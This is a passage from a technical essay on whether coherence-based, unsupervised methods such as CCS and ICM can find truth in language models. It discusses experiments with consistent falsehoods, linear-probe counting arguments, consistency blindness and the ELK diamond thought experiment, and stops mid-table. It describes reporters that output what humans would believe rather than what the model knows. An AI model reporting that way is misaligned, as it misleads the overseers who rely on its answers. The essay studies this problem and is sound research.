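Correct and wrong solutions are equally common in the training data, so a model that reproduces their frequencies gives correct answers 50% of the time. A higher share indicates a preference for correct answers.

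With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models had a share of 59.0%. With a single false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes. Solution length may explain at least part of the shortfall below 50%, which the first version of the preprint interpreted as a preference for the falsehood. The false rules produced solutions that were 0.58 characters shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities because the probability of a text is a product with one factor for each character. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

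Krestnikov repeated the experiment on a second corpus, in which each text gave just one answer, correct half the time. This table shows how often the correct answer beat a single random error (pair accuracy) as well as its share of the probability:

| Parameters | First corpus, random errors: pair accuracy | First corpus, random errors: share | Second corpus, random errors: share | Second corpus, one false rule: share |
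|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The small models' low shares can arise without any preference for errors, because a model that has not learned the mathematics spreads its probability over the whole list of answers, nearly all of which are wrong. Krestnikov checked this on a related set of problems by training models on correct solutions only, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. The low shares could therefore hide a small preference for the truth in the small models. The largest size is the only one at which both corpora show such a preference.

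The effect is modest, at nine percentage points, and compression may not explain it. The table of bits concerned whole labelings, whereas the share concerns the total probability of all wrong answers to one problem. A learner that minimized its training loss perfectly would settle at a share of exactly 50%, whether the errors were random or followed a rule. Moving to 59% would raise its loss by only 0.024 bits per answer, so training barely penalizes the move but doesn't reward it. Krestnikov's informal argument is about a learner that encodes the more compressible system well and the other one poorly. He now calls compression an interpretation of the results rather than something the experiments measured. The share also leaves out the probability of wrong answers that aren't on the list. If models trained on random errors put more probability on such answers, 59% overstates the true preference.

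### Why pairwise comparisons exaggerate the preference

The first version relied on pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Averaging over the characters of each solution reduces the effect of length. However, a model with no preference can pass this test.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 50% probability and divides the rest equally among five wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 10%, so the correct one is more probable than any of them. The correct answer can be the most probable even when the model puts most of its probability on errors. At 3.5 million parameters, the correct answer had an 18.6% share. If the remaining 81.4% were spread evenly over eight wrong answers, each would have about 10%, still less than the correct answer.

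This mattered most for an experiment that seemed to confirm the compression argument in detail. Krestnikov trained 3.5-million-parameter models on corpora in which $N$ false rules competed, with a random choice of rule for each problem. Each rule is short, but a compressor must also record which rule applies to each problem, and this takes one bit per problem for two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. If truth benefits from the extra bits needed to describe the falsehood, its advantage should appear at $N = 2$ and then grow with $N$. The pair accuracies fit this prediction very well, but the shares do not.

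| False rules | Pair accuracy | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 78% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 85% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88% | 38.7% |

Adding a second rule split the false half of the probability in two and left the correct answer's probability unchanged. A second experiment lengthened the false rule's description in steps by giving it a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one false answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against the whole family of possible false answers.

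Krestnikov therefore withdrew three claims: that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the falsehood, that it exists at every model size, and that models favor consistent errors over the truth. The last finding was due to the length effect.

One result goes against the remaining claim that a single false rule is as predictable as the truth. When the false rule stored just one constant, the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest models to 55.6% in the largest. Neither length nor splitting can explain this, because solution lengths were almost identical and each problem had only one false answer. If the false rule changes the correct answer by the stored constant, it needs everything the true rule needs plus the constant, which might make it slightly harder to learn. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule decide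 the outcome.

In a search for coherent labelings, however, splitting probability among false labelings is a real advantage for the truth, not a flaw in the measurement. The truth only has to be more probable than each individual false labeling, no matter how probable they are in total. Pair accuracy exaggerates the probability a model gives the truth, but it is close to what matters when searching for the single most probable answer. The same effect appeared when models wrote their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a false rule. The gap existed at every size, including sizes at which the share on the first corpus showed no preference for the truth.

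Krestnikov's models also scored one answer at a time. Nothing in his corpora tied the answers to a source, so they gave a model no evidence that one correct answer makes others more likely. If the model gives the true rule and the false rule equal probability on each problem independently, all $2^n$ combinations of their answers to $n$ problems are equally coherent. Coherence can rule out the mixed combinations only if the model has learned from its training text that a source tends to stick to one system, as in the doctrine example.

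### When the model can predict the error

If description length does not change the share, predictability might. In Krestnikov's best-controlled experiment, each wrong answer to a multiplication problem is the correct product plus an offset from a table with ten entries. The experiment keeps the table fixed and varies the corpus's selector, the rule that picks the entry. The models have 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and use the design of Qwen3, a family of open language models.

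An easy selector uses the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. Harder ones add the last digits of two or three numbers. Two further conditions draw on the whole list of about 17 wrong answers, either at random or by a formula involving all the numbers. No model learned the formula. Krestnikov measured the share of the correct answer on problems that the models had not seen. A model that only reproduced frequencies would have a share between 50% and 51.3%.

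| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula the models did not learn | 56.1% | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By three digits | 47.6% | 48.8% | not run |
| By two digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | not run |
| By one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule throughout | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers (calibration) | 97.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% |

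The formula that no model learned is as deterministic as the one-digit selector, yet its results match those for random errors. The outcome therefore depends on whether the particular model can predict the error, which it may fail to do even when the error follows a rule. A falsehood that is effectively random to a weak model could be predictable enough to a stronger one to compete with the truth.

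When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the selector picks, the correct answer had 65.1% at 474 million parameters, so the one-digit row does not establish that models prefer a falsehood they can predict. Combining the two averages suggests that the correct answer had roughly 43% of the probability, the selected wrong answer 23%, and the other wrong answers 33%. Much of the lost probability went to errors that the selector would not have produced, as expected from a model unsure of its arithmetic. Krestnikov says he cannot use his data to distinguish a shift toward the falsehood from lower confidence in the correct answer. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned multiplication equally well.

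The preference against random errors may also depend on the model's design. A model of almost the same size, with 413 million parameters but built like the older GPT-2, had a share of 51.2% on new problems, within the range that frequency alone would give. Smaller models of that design had shares below 50%, including the 86-million-parameter model, which had reached 59.0% on the problems it was trained on.

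### Unequal frequencies

All these experiments gave correct and wrong answers equal weight. When Krestnikov changed the proportions for a single false rule, the smallest models preferred the majority answer. They chose the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training texts followed the false rule, in 85% when 70% did, and in 90% when 80% did. Splitting can't distort these numbers, because each problem had only one false answer.

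Random errors had to be far more common to do the same damage. In 86-million-parameter models trained on four random errors for each correct solution, the correct answer's share was 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give, and it was the more probable answer in 76% of the pairwise comparisons. A correct answer that made up a fifth of the data was therefore still usually more probable than any particular random error, whereas one that made up two fifths was usually less probable than a single consistent falsehood. The two experiments used different corpora and model sizes, so their percentages are only roughly comparable, but the contrast is what the bit counts predict.

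### The reply from pretraining

Qiu and colleagues address this objection, using conspiracy theories as the example, and deny that coherence optimization will settle on just any consistent falsehood. Most consistent falsehoods contradict the model's pretraining text, so they start with a much lower coherence score than the truth. Stronger reasoning also helps by exposing contradictions that are not obvious from the training data. Qiu and colleagues concede that the search may end at a coherent falsehood if the truth takes more bits to encode under the prior than an average labeling.

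The part about reasoning has some support. Krestnikov's false rule for brackets is not really consistent. It gives $2(1+3) = 2 + 3 = 5$, but $2(3+1) = 6 + 1 = 7$ with the terms in the other order. Comparing the two results shows that the rule is wrong, but predicting one solution at a time doesn't require that comparison, and the false rule survived training. When Krestnikov built checks from other areas of mathematics into the problems solved by false rules, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest models and from 51% to 61% in the largest. He did not measure the share in this experiment, so part of the rise may come from splitting.

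Other falsehoods contain no contradiction. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had names replaced by a fixed rule, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". On paragraphs the models had not seen, they preferred the original to the altered version in 46% to 49% of comparisons. If a text exchanged two names *everywhere*, every inference from the original would carry over to the altered version, so reasoning within the text could not expose the exchange. Only unaltered text could expose it, and whether it did would depend on how much of that text the model had seen.

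Qiu and colleagues make a stronger claim about deception, that optimizing for joint plausibility across many related contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful". This is false in general, because in the doctrine example the doctrine's answers are jointly more plausible than the true ones. Their experiment with deceptive solutions doesn't test such a case, because they didn't instruct GPT-5 to follow one false system throughout. If each solution was wrong in its own way, the experiment tested scattered errors, for which the compression argument already favors the truth.

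They also argue that, historically, ideologies that look wrong in hindsight, such as the moral defense of slavery, were almost always exposed by their incoherence with new observations, such as the idea of universal human rights. But this example depends on a new idea coming from outside. A search for the most coherent labeling of an earlier period's texts would not have had that idea, and might have kept the ideology.

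### Falsehoods that are common in the training data

The reply therefore depends on its premise that the pretrained model assigns the falsehood a lower probability than the truth. This is very plausible for a fringe theory that thousands of ordinary texts contradict, but it fails for a falsehood that most texts repeat. Suppose the prior gives the true labeling a probability of 0.4 and one popular but false labeling 0.6. The true labeling then takes 1.32 bits to encode and an average labeling takes 0.97, which violates the condition that Qiu and colleagues set. With only two candidate labelings, their condition holds exactly when the true one is more probable, so it can't help show that.

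Many popular errors can also form one consistent labeling, because the single rule of answering as most people would generates them all. This labeling agrees with the truth on most questions, so ordinary text supports it almost everywhere and contradicts it only where someone has corrected an error.

Those corrections can be enough for a method like ICM to label a falsehood correctly. Such a method uses the probability of the label "False" after a claim, and this can be high even for a claim that people repeat constantly, provided that others often call it a myth. A model trained on many lists of common misconceptions may classify them correctly even though the misconceptions are more common in its training data than the corrections. So the reply could hold for many well-known errors, including the kind in TruthfulQA. Good results on such questions would then be weak evidence that the method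 can identify errors that nobody has corrected yet.

Even a rare falsehood is safe to ignore only up to a certain number of questions. The model pays for its rarity once, when it selects the false system, and not again for each answer. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 sources aim at the truth but get each answer wrong with an independent probability of 1%, while the remaining source recites a doctrine word for word. For $n$ questions,

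$$P(\text{truth}) \approx 0.999 \times 0.99^n, \qquad P(\text{doctrine}) \approx 0.001$$

With 688 or more questions, the doctrine is the more coherent labeling, for the same reason that "all False" beat a more accurate labeling in the earlier example with 100 answers. If the doctrine's followers also made mistakes 1% of the time, the truth would keep its 999-to-1 advantage however many questions we asked. A search for the most coherent labeling is thus more likely to choose a falsehood that people copy verbatim, such as a propaganda text, than one that they restate in their own words and sometimes get wrong.

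## Whether more constraints leave only the truth

A false doctrine can pass the consistency checks in CCS and ICM partly because CCS compares each claim only with its negation and ICM checks only for pairs of labels that clash. The doctrine might still break other rules, so perhaps enough rules would leave only the truth.

Take the statements 7 + 5 = 12 (A), 7 + 5 = 13 (B) and 9 + 4 = 13 (C) again. They have eight labelings. Suppose we require the labels to match some complete table of sums in which raising either number by one raises the sum by one. Every such table has the form

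$$f(m, n) = m + n + c$$

for some constant $c$. With $c = 0$ the labels are true, false, true. With $c = 1$ the table contains 7 + 5 = 13 and 9 + 4 = 14, so the labels are false, true, false. Any other $c$ makes all three false. Three labelings survive, and if we also insist that A or B is true, two survive: the truth and its exact reversal.

Adding more sums would not rule out the table with $c = 1$, because that table obeys the rule everywhere. But a single known sum, such as 0 + 0 = 0, forces $c = 0$ and settles every other label. We call an item an anchor if we know its true label from outside the method.

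### Counting the labelings that survive

The table gives the number of consistent labelings for several kinds of constraint. The last column gives a number of anchors that is enough to determine all the labels if chosen well.

| Items | Constraint | All labelings | Consistent labelings | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated claims and their negations | a claim and its negation get opposite labels | $2^{200}$ | $2^{100}$ | 100 |
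| "warm", "rainy", "warm and rainy" | the meaning of "and" | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 questions with 4 answers each | exactly one answer per question is right | $2^{40}$ | $4^{10} = 2^{20}$ | 10 |
| 45 comparisons among 10 responses | the comparisons form a ranking | $2^{45}$ | $10! \approx 2^{22}$ | 9 |
| 100 claims in 5 connected groups | known same-or-different relations | $2^{100}$ | $2^{5}$ | 5 |

If a claim and its negation must get opposite labels, $n$ unrelated claims still have $2^n$ possible labelings, because we can label each claim freely and that fixes the label of its negation. If exactly one of the $k$ answers to each question must be labeled correct, $n$ questions have $k^n$ labelings. ICM's rule for such questions only forbids labeling two answers correct, so it also allows questions with no correct answer, which leaves $(k+1)^n$ labelings. With ten questions and four answers each,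 that is about 9.8 million labelings instead of about one million.

Adding compound statements excludes no labeling of the original claims, even though compounds connect claims that negation leaves separate. For example, adding "warm and rainy" to "warm" and "rainy" doubles the number of labelings from four to eight, and the meaning of "and" rules out four of those. Two claims have 16 compounds, counting logically equivalent ones once. Those 16 statements have 65,536 labelings, of which four are consistent.

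This holds for any set of statements. A labeling is logically consistent if there is a possible world in which exactly the statements labeled True are true. That world also determines the label of any statement we add, so every consistent labeling of the original set extends to a consistent labeling of the larger one. A stricter logical check can expose contradictions that a weaker one misses. For example, checking only for reversed comparisons would allow all $2^{45}$ outcomes in the table, although most contain a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. But logic can't exclude any possible world, so we need facts that logic doesn't supply to narrow the labelings to one.

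Compound statements can also distinguish a labeling from its reversal, and Burns and colleagues use them this way to orient a probe. In this example, they can do so only if "warm" and "rainy" have different truth values.

Mathematics is a partial exception, because a correct sum is true in every possible world. If the constraints include all the rules of addition, only one labeling of A, B and C satisfies them. One of these rules, $n + 0 = n$, plays the same role as the anchor in the first example. However, a program that enforces all the rules has to add the numbers itself, so it no longer needs a language model.

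Facts about the whole set usually narrow down the labels very little. If we know that exactly 500 of 1,000 claims are true, about $2^{995}$ of the $2^{1000}$ labelings remain. Facts that connect individual claims can narrow them down much more. Suppose we know for certain pairs of claims whether their labels are the same or different. If we draw the claims as points and the known relations as lines, the claims fall into $c$ connected groups. Choosing the label of one claim in a group fixes all the others in that group, so there are $2^c$ consistent labelings, and one anchor per group determines every label.

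Logic alone gives us few such relations, since it connects a claim to its negation and paraphrases but not to claims about other subjects. To connect "the Nile flows through Egypt" with "the Danube flows through Hungary", we would need to know a fact such as "this atlas has either both rivers right or both wrong".

The relations also have to be reliable. If each one independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a label ten relations away from the anchor is right with probability 91%, and a label 100 relations away with probability 57%. Relations that close a loop don't reduce the number of permitted labelings, but they help find such mistakes, because the number of "different" relations around any loop must be even. A wrong constraint can exclude the truth. If someone lists "12" and "twelve" as separate answers and requires exactly one to be right, no permitted labeling is correct.

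### The same objection in philosophy

Philosophers have discussed this problem for more than a century, as an objection to the theory that truth consists in coherence. In a chapter from 1912, available as Standard Ebooks' *Truth and Falsehood*, Bertrand Russell argues that we have no reason to think that only one coherent body of beliefs is possible. A novelist with enough imagination could invent a past that fits everything we know and still differs from the real one. Scientists, too, often have several hypotheses that account for all the known facts, and nothing guarantees that they will find new facts to exclude all but one. (Russell may have been attacking a position that nobody held. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, believe that none of the philosophers usually labeled coherence theorists accepted it in this form.)

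One reply is to pick the most comprehensive or the simplest coherent system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* rejects this because two systems could be equally large or equally simple. Exact ties are a minor worry for a numerical score. If simplicity is measured by description length, for instance, one labeling will usually have a slightly shorter description than all the others, but it need not be the true one.

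A better reply is that truth is coherence with what people believe. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of propositions, but nobody believes that set. This reply relies on a fact from outside the propositions themselves, namely which set people believe. Using a pretrained model's prior over labelings is similar, because the prior favors labelings that resemble what people have written. Ralph Walker objected in 1989 that coherence theorists can't simply assume a fact about which set people believe, because an arbitrary set can also include "people believe that Jane Austen was hanged for murder". James Young answered that it can be an objective fact that people believe some set, even if the truth of every proposition, including those about belief, consists in coherence with that set.

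Walker's observation also applies to labelings, whichever side of this exchange is right. Adding the statement "the other labels in this set are correct" to a set doesn't help identify the truth, because any consistent labeling of the other items can also label that statement True. An anchor excludes something only if we fix its label ourselves.

The search methods use coherence as evidence of truth, not as its definition, so most of Russell's argument is compatible with them. Nicholas Rescher defended this more modest view, on which coherence is a good but fallible test. The view is still open to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls the isolation objection, that it is unclear how the mere fact that beliefs fit together could tell us anything about the world. Russell allowed that coherence is often an important test of truth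 "after a certain amount of truth has become known". In the example with the sums, one anchor was enough, but for 100 unrelated claims all 100 labels would have to be known first, so the test adds nothing.

### How many labelings a linear probe allows

CCS has another constraint besides consistency, because its probe is linear and answers "Yes" exactly when $\theta \cdot d_i > 0$. For $N$ activation differences $d_i$ in $D$ dimensions, Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 gives the number of labelings that some $\theta$ can produce:

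$$C(N, D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The theorem requires the differences to be in general position, which means that any $D$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Here are some values:

| Contrast pairs, $N$ | Dimensions, $D$ | All labelings | Labelings a linear probe can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | $2^{4{,}096}$ | all of them |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | $2^{8{,}192}$ | exactly half |
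| 10,000 | 4,096 | $2^{10{,}000}$ | about $2^{9{,}757}$ |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | $2^{100{,}000}$ | about $2^{24{,}657}$ |
| 10,000 | 100 | $2^{10{,}000}$ | about $2^{798}$ |

With up to 4,096 pairs, linearity excludes no labelings, or almost none once CCS has subtracted the averages. With 10,000 pairs, only about one labeling in $10^{73}$ remains, but that still leaves $2^{9{,}757}$. Adding more pairs shrinks the share further but increases the number that remain. Real activations often vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the last row uses 100. Even then, about $2^{798}$ labelings of 10,000 pairs are possible.

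The tiny share of surviving labelings helps only if we have trusted labels. If the right answers to 10,000 questions had nothing to do with the activations, the probability that a linear probe could fit them all would be only about $10^{-73}$. A perfect fit to trusted labels would therefore be excellent evidence that the activations encode the truth. An unsupervised search can't use this evidence because it has no trusted labels, and each of the $2^{9{,}757}$ surviving labelings has a probe that fits it perfectly.

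The constraints might exclude the true labeling too. Even the probes that Burns and colleagues trained with the true labels made errors. With enough questions from such datasets, no linear probe could reproduce the true labeling exactly, so requiring linearity would exclude it along with almost all other labelings. We could then hope at best for a labeling close to the truth.

Cover's theorem does not imply that training picks one of the surviving labelings at random, because most of them need large weights that training is unlikely to reach. A simple case shows how large. Suppose each difference consists of a shared feature of size $a$, which is positive or negative depending on the question, plus a noise vector of length $\ell$ that is at right angles to the feature and to all the other noise vectors. To follow the feature with a score of at least $m$ in absolute value on every pair, the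 probe needs weights of length about $m/a$. To produce a labeling unrelated to the feature, it has to use the noise vectors:

$$\theta = \frac{m}{\ell^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \|\theta\| = \frac{m\sqrt{N}}{\ell}$$

Here $y_i = \pm 1$ is the desired label of pair $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is its noise vector. With $a = \ell = 1$, $m = 3$ and 2,500 pairs, the required lengths are 3 and 150.

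So most of the labelings that Cover's theorem counts are not serious competitors. The serious ones follow a feature the model represents strongly, and there may be only a few of them. But neither the count nor this calculation gives a reason to expect truth to win over another feature of the same size.

### Why consistency measurements cannot detect a shared error

*Relational Response Fields* (Song, 2026) proves a version of the many-systems objection for numerical answers. People can question a language model but not inspect it. They ask it several versions of a question whose right answers are related in a known way. For example, its answer for the length of a bridge in centimeters should be 100 times its answer in meters.

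Collect the answers in a vector $z$. Each relation has a residual, which is the amount by which the answers violate it, such as $z_2 - 100 z_1$ for the bridge. If the relations are linear, a matrix $D$ turns the answers into the list of residuals $Dz$. The kernel of $D$ is the set of all changes $h$ to the answers for which $Dh = 0$. Song calls the following theorem consistency blindness. For every $h$ in the kernel,

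$$D(z + h) = Dz + Dh = Dz$$

A method given only the residuals therefore receives the same input for $z$ and for $z + h$. If either could be the right set of answers, the method must be wrong about at least one of them. Song also proves that the distances from any estimate to $z$ and to $z + h$ add up to at least the length of $h$, so in one of the two cases the estimate is off by at least half that length.

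If the bridge is 200 meters long and the model answers 300 meters and 30,000 centimeters, the change is $h = (100,\ 10{,}000)$ and the residual is zero. Also asking for the length in feet would add one relation and one unknown, so the model could still be wrong by the same factor in all three units. In a simulation, Song shifted a whole set of answers along the kernel. The total violation was $2.5 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, but the answers were at a distance of 0.877 from the truth.

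The count of $2^c$ labelings has the same explanation. If we write True as 1 and False as 0 and calculate modulo 2, so that $1 + 1 = 0$, then "same" means $y_i + y_j = 0$ and "different" means $y_i + y_j = 1$. We get all the other consistent labelings from one by adding an $h$ with $h_i + h_j = 0$ for every relation. This $h$ must be constant within each connected group, so there are two choices for each of the $c$ groups and $2^c$ labelings in total.

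The theorem also applies to CCS. Its consistency term measures only whether $p(x^+) + p(x^-) = 1$, so raising $p(x^+)$ and lowering $p(x^-)$ by the same amount doesn't change it. The kernel contains one such direction for every question, so consistency alone can't exclude any set of answers. This agrees with Farquhar and colleagues' theorems.

### Shrinking the kernel

An anchor measures something that the relations don't. If a matrix $A$ describes what the anchors measure, the undetectable changes are those in the kernels of both matrices, $\ker D \cap \ker A$. Suppose we ask a question in two phrasings that should have the same answer. Then

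$$D = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \ker D = \{(s, s)\}$$

because adding the same $s$ to both answers is undetectable. If we know the right answer to the first phrasing, $A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$. The anchor registers the change $(s, s)$ as $s$, so only $s = 0$ remains undetectable.

A new relation also helps if it responds to a change that was undetectable before. Repeating an old relation never helps, so checking one answer can be more useful than adding a thousand paraphrases of one question. When Song repeated each relation up to 16 times, with weights adjusted so that copies did not count as extra evidence, the measure of how well the true answers can be recovered stayed at 0.309. Anchoring six separate pairs of related answers raised the corresponding measure from 0 to 0.524, and exact recovery became possible only once every pair had an anchor.

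Isolated errors are an important exception. Suppose at most $k$ answers are wrong and there is no noise. Song proves that we can then identify every error exactly when the remaining kernel contains no nonzero change that affects $2k$ or fewer answers. With four paraphrases of one question, the only undetectable changes shift all four answers together. If at most one answer is wrong, we can identify it without an anchor because the other three agree. If two may be wrong, they can agree with each other, which leaves the answers split two against two. A common misconception changes all four answers at once, so the assumption of isolated errors fails for the errors we most need help with.

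Song also tested real models on 128 mathematics questions, each in four related versions. The table compares the models' own answers with a majority vote that uses the relations and with a verifier, an external check that selects among the candidate answers.

| Model | Own answer | Vote using relations | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 37.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
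| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.5% | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Using the relations changed the mathematics results by only two to four questions in either direction. The verifier picked a correct answer whenever at least one candidate was right. On 64 programming tasks, where the methods compare what programs do when they run, relations helped the smallest model much more, raising its accuracy from 31.2% to 68.8%, compared with 75.0% for the verifier. The comparison is not quite fair because the methods used different numbers of queries. Still, the mathematics results are what we would expect if many of the models' errors were not isolated.

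### Extending CCS to many related events

Hess and Levine (2024) propose adding richer constraints to CCS itself. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, start with any list of events and a list $q$ of probability estimates for them. The estimates are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. If not, their incoherence is the distance to the nearest coherent list:

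$$L^*(q) = \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \sum_i \ell(p_i, q_i)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far apart two probabilities are.

The consistency term of CCS is a special case. Take one event and its complement, with estimates $q_1$ and $q_2$, and use $\ell(p, q) = 2(p-q)^2$. A coherent list has the form $(p, 1-p)$. If the estimates add up to $1 + \delta$, each entry of the nearest coherent list is $\delta/2$ below the corresponding estimate, so the incoherence is $2(\delta/2)^2 + 2(\delta/2)^2 = \delta^2$. This equals $(q_1 + q_2 - 1)^2$, the consistency term in the CCS loss.

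With more events, the measure can detect contradictions that CCS misses. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "warm", 0.8 for "rainy" and 0.4 for "warm and rainy", and gives each negation the remaining probability, so the CCS consistency term is zero. If the probabilities of "warm" and "rainy" are 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of both must be at least 0.7, so the outputs contradict each other. The nearest coherent estimates are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the incoherence is $3 \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.06$.

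Coherent estimates for these three events form a tetrahedron that fills one sixth of the cube of all possible estimates. Its corners, written in the order "warm", "rainy", "warm and rainy", are the four consistent labelings:

$$(1,1,1), \quad (1,0,0), \quad (0,1,0), \quad (0,0,0)$$

The coherent estimates are exactly the weighted averages of the possible worlds' labelings, so every possible world's labeling is coherent and has $L^* = 0$, no matter how many events we include.

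Hess and Levine suggest training several probes at once, for example one per layer, on several phrasings of several related events. The total loss would be the incoherence of all the outputs plus a term that rewards decisive answers. One of their options for that term is the entropy of the least decisive distribution that fits the corrected estimates. If the events distinguish all the possible worlds, only one distribution fits each world's labeling, and it puts all its probability on that world, so the entropy is zero. So a probe that could compute any function would have as many perfect solutions as there are consistent labelings.

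Computation time is another limitation. Finding the nearest coherent estimates takes time roughly proportional to the number of events times the number of possible worlds, and 20 independent claims have about a million possible worlds. In practice, one would have to apply the constraint to many small groups of claims.

### Which rival features the constraints could exclude

Extra constraints may still help a linear probe, because it has to use the same direction for every statement. Its labels for compounds can't be set separately, so the feature it measures has to combine in the way that truth does. Pleasantness, which seemed to be the largest feature on COPA, probably doesn't. Suppose a probe for pleasantness outputs 0.9 for a pleasant claim, 0.1 for an unpleasant one and 0.5 for the two joined by "and". A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so the nearest coherent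 estimates are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the incoherence is 0.16, compared with 0 for a perfect truth probe.

A feature that tracks majority opinion can also violate the constraint, although on many subjects it would rarely do so. Suppose one person believes both $p$ and $q$, a second believes only $p$, and a third believes only $q$. A majority believes $p$ and a majority believes $q$, but only one of the three believes "$p$ and $q$". The beliefs of one consistent person never violate the constraint, but that person might be a conspiracy theorist, so even a perfect test of this kind would fail to rule out some false features.

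Richer constraints would thus reduce the number of rival features without bringing it to zero. Whether this improves accuracy is an empirical question. One could train linear probes on the same model with three different losses:

- the CCS loss on simple claims and their negations
- the CCS loss on simple claims, compound claims and all their negations
- the same texts as in the previous condition, plus the constraint that links each compound to its parts

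Comparing the last two conditions would separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of having more data. The dataset should contain one rival feature that violates the constraint, such as pleasantness, and another that satisfies it, such as the opinions of a consistent character described in the prompt. The experiment should measure accuracy on new simple questions where truth and the rival disagree, over all random starts. The rule for choosing the orientation should use no labels. If the constraint works as intended, it should raise accuracy when the rival is pleasantness and make little difference when the rival is the character's opinions.

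An even simpler test needs no unsupervised training. It uses labels to find the truth direction and the rival's direction, gives both probes the same length, and compares their losses with and without the constraint. The constraint helps if it makes the truth direction's loss lower than the rival's. It could also do the reverse, because a model may represent the truth of compound statements along a different direction from the truth of simple ones. Training a labeled probe on simple claims and testing it on compound ones would reveal this problem in advance.

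We should also compare the results with what a few anchors would achieve. If a rival feature disagrees with the truth on half of the questions, it has about a one in a thousand chance of matching ten randomly chosen true labels. If it disagrees on only 10% of the questions, as popular opinion might, it has a 35% chance of matching all ten, and we need 44 labels to bring that chance below 1%. Extra constraints would be most valuable for questions where nobody can supply those 44 labels, but an experiment that measures accuracy has to use questions with known answers.

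## Whether a preference for simple reporters favors the truth

A few anchors can rule out a rival feature if it gets one of them wrong. But a feature that tracks what people would conclude is wrong only where people are wrong, so it matches every answer people can supply. Something other than the anchors then has to favor the truth. One candidate is the simplicity of the function that produces the labels, rather than of the labeling itself.

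### Two reporters that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this idea in a thought experiment. A camera watches a diamond in a vault. A model called the predictor receives the first part of the video and a planned sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. To predict well, it has to keep track of things the camera doesn't show, such as a thief putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

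People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers. At least two reporters fit this training data perfectly. The direct translator reports the diamond's location as the predictor's state represents it. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from that state, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion. The two disagree only when the video would mislead people, which never happens in the training data.

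Training minimizes the loss on the answers plus a weighted penalty. If the simulator and the translator have equal losses on the answers, training selects the one with the lower penalty. Their losses are equal only if the labels contain no mistakes, because the simulator reproduces people's mistakes and the translator doesn't. If the translator's weighted penalty is 1,000 bits lower and each mislabeled example adds 10 bits to its loss, 100 mislabeled examples cancel the advantage. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, since training can still select a reporter with a strictly lower penalty if the errors are few enough.

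### Penalizing length

The translator needs a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's state. The simulator has to reason from a video to a conclusion, so it also needs to represent how the concepts relate to one another. This suggests that the translator is shorter, especially if the reporter only has to answer one kind of question, because the translator then needs just a few definitions while the simulator still needs most of the human model.

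However, the length of the definitions depends on the predictor. If the predictor's state lists the position of every object, the translator can find the diamond with a short lookup. If the state describes atoms or quantum fields, the translator needs a longer definition of a diamond in those terms. The simulator's length stays the same, because it reads only the video and the actions. Christiano and colleagues concede that physics doesn't have endless levels of description, but they think other mismatches between the predictor's concepts and ours could have the same effect.

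Their most detailed example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that has five live cells and moves diagonally. The translator needs the cell pattern of each object, and the simulator needs a description of how each object behaves. Suppose there are six kinds of object, each behavior takes 200 bits to describe, and a pattern in a square of $k \times k$ cells takes $k^2$ bits:

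| Side of the square, $k$ | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cells | 150 bits | 1,200 bits |
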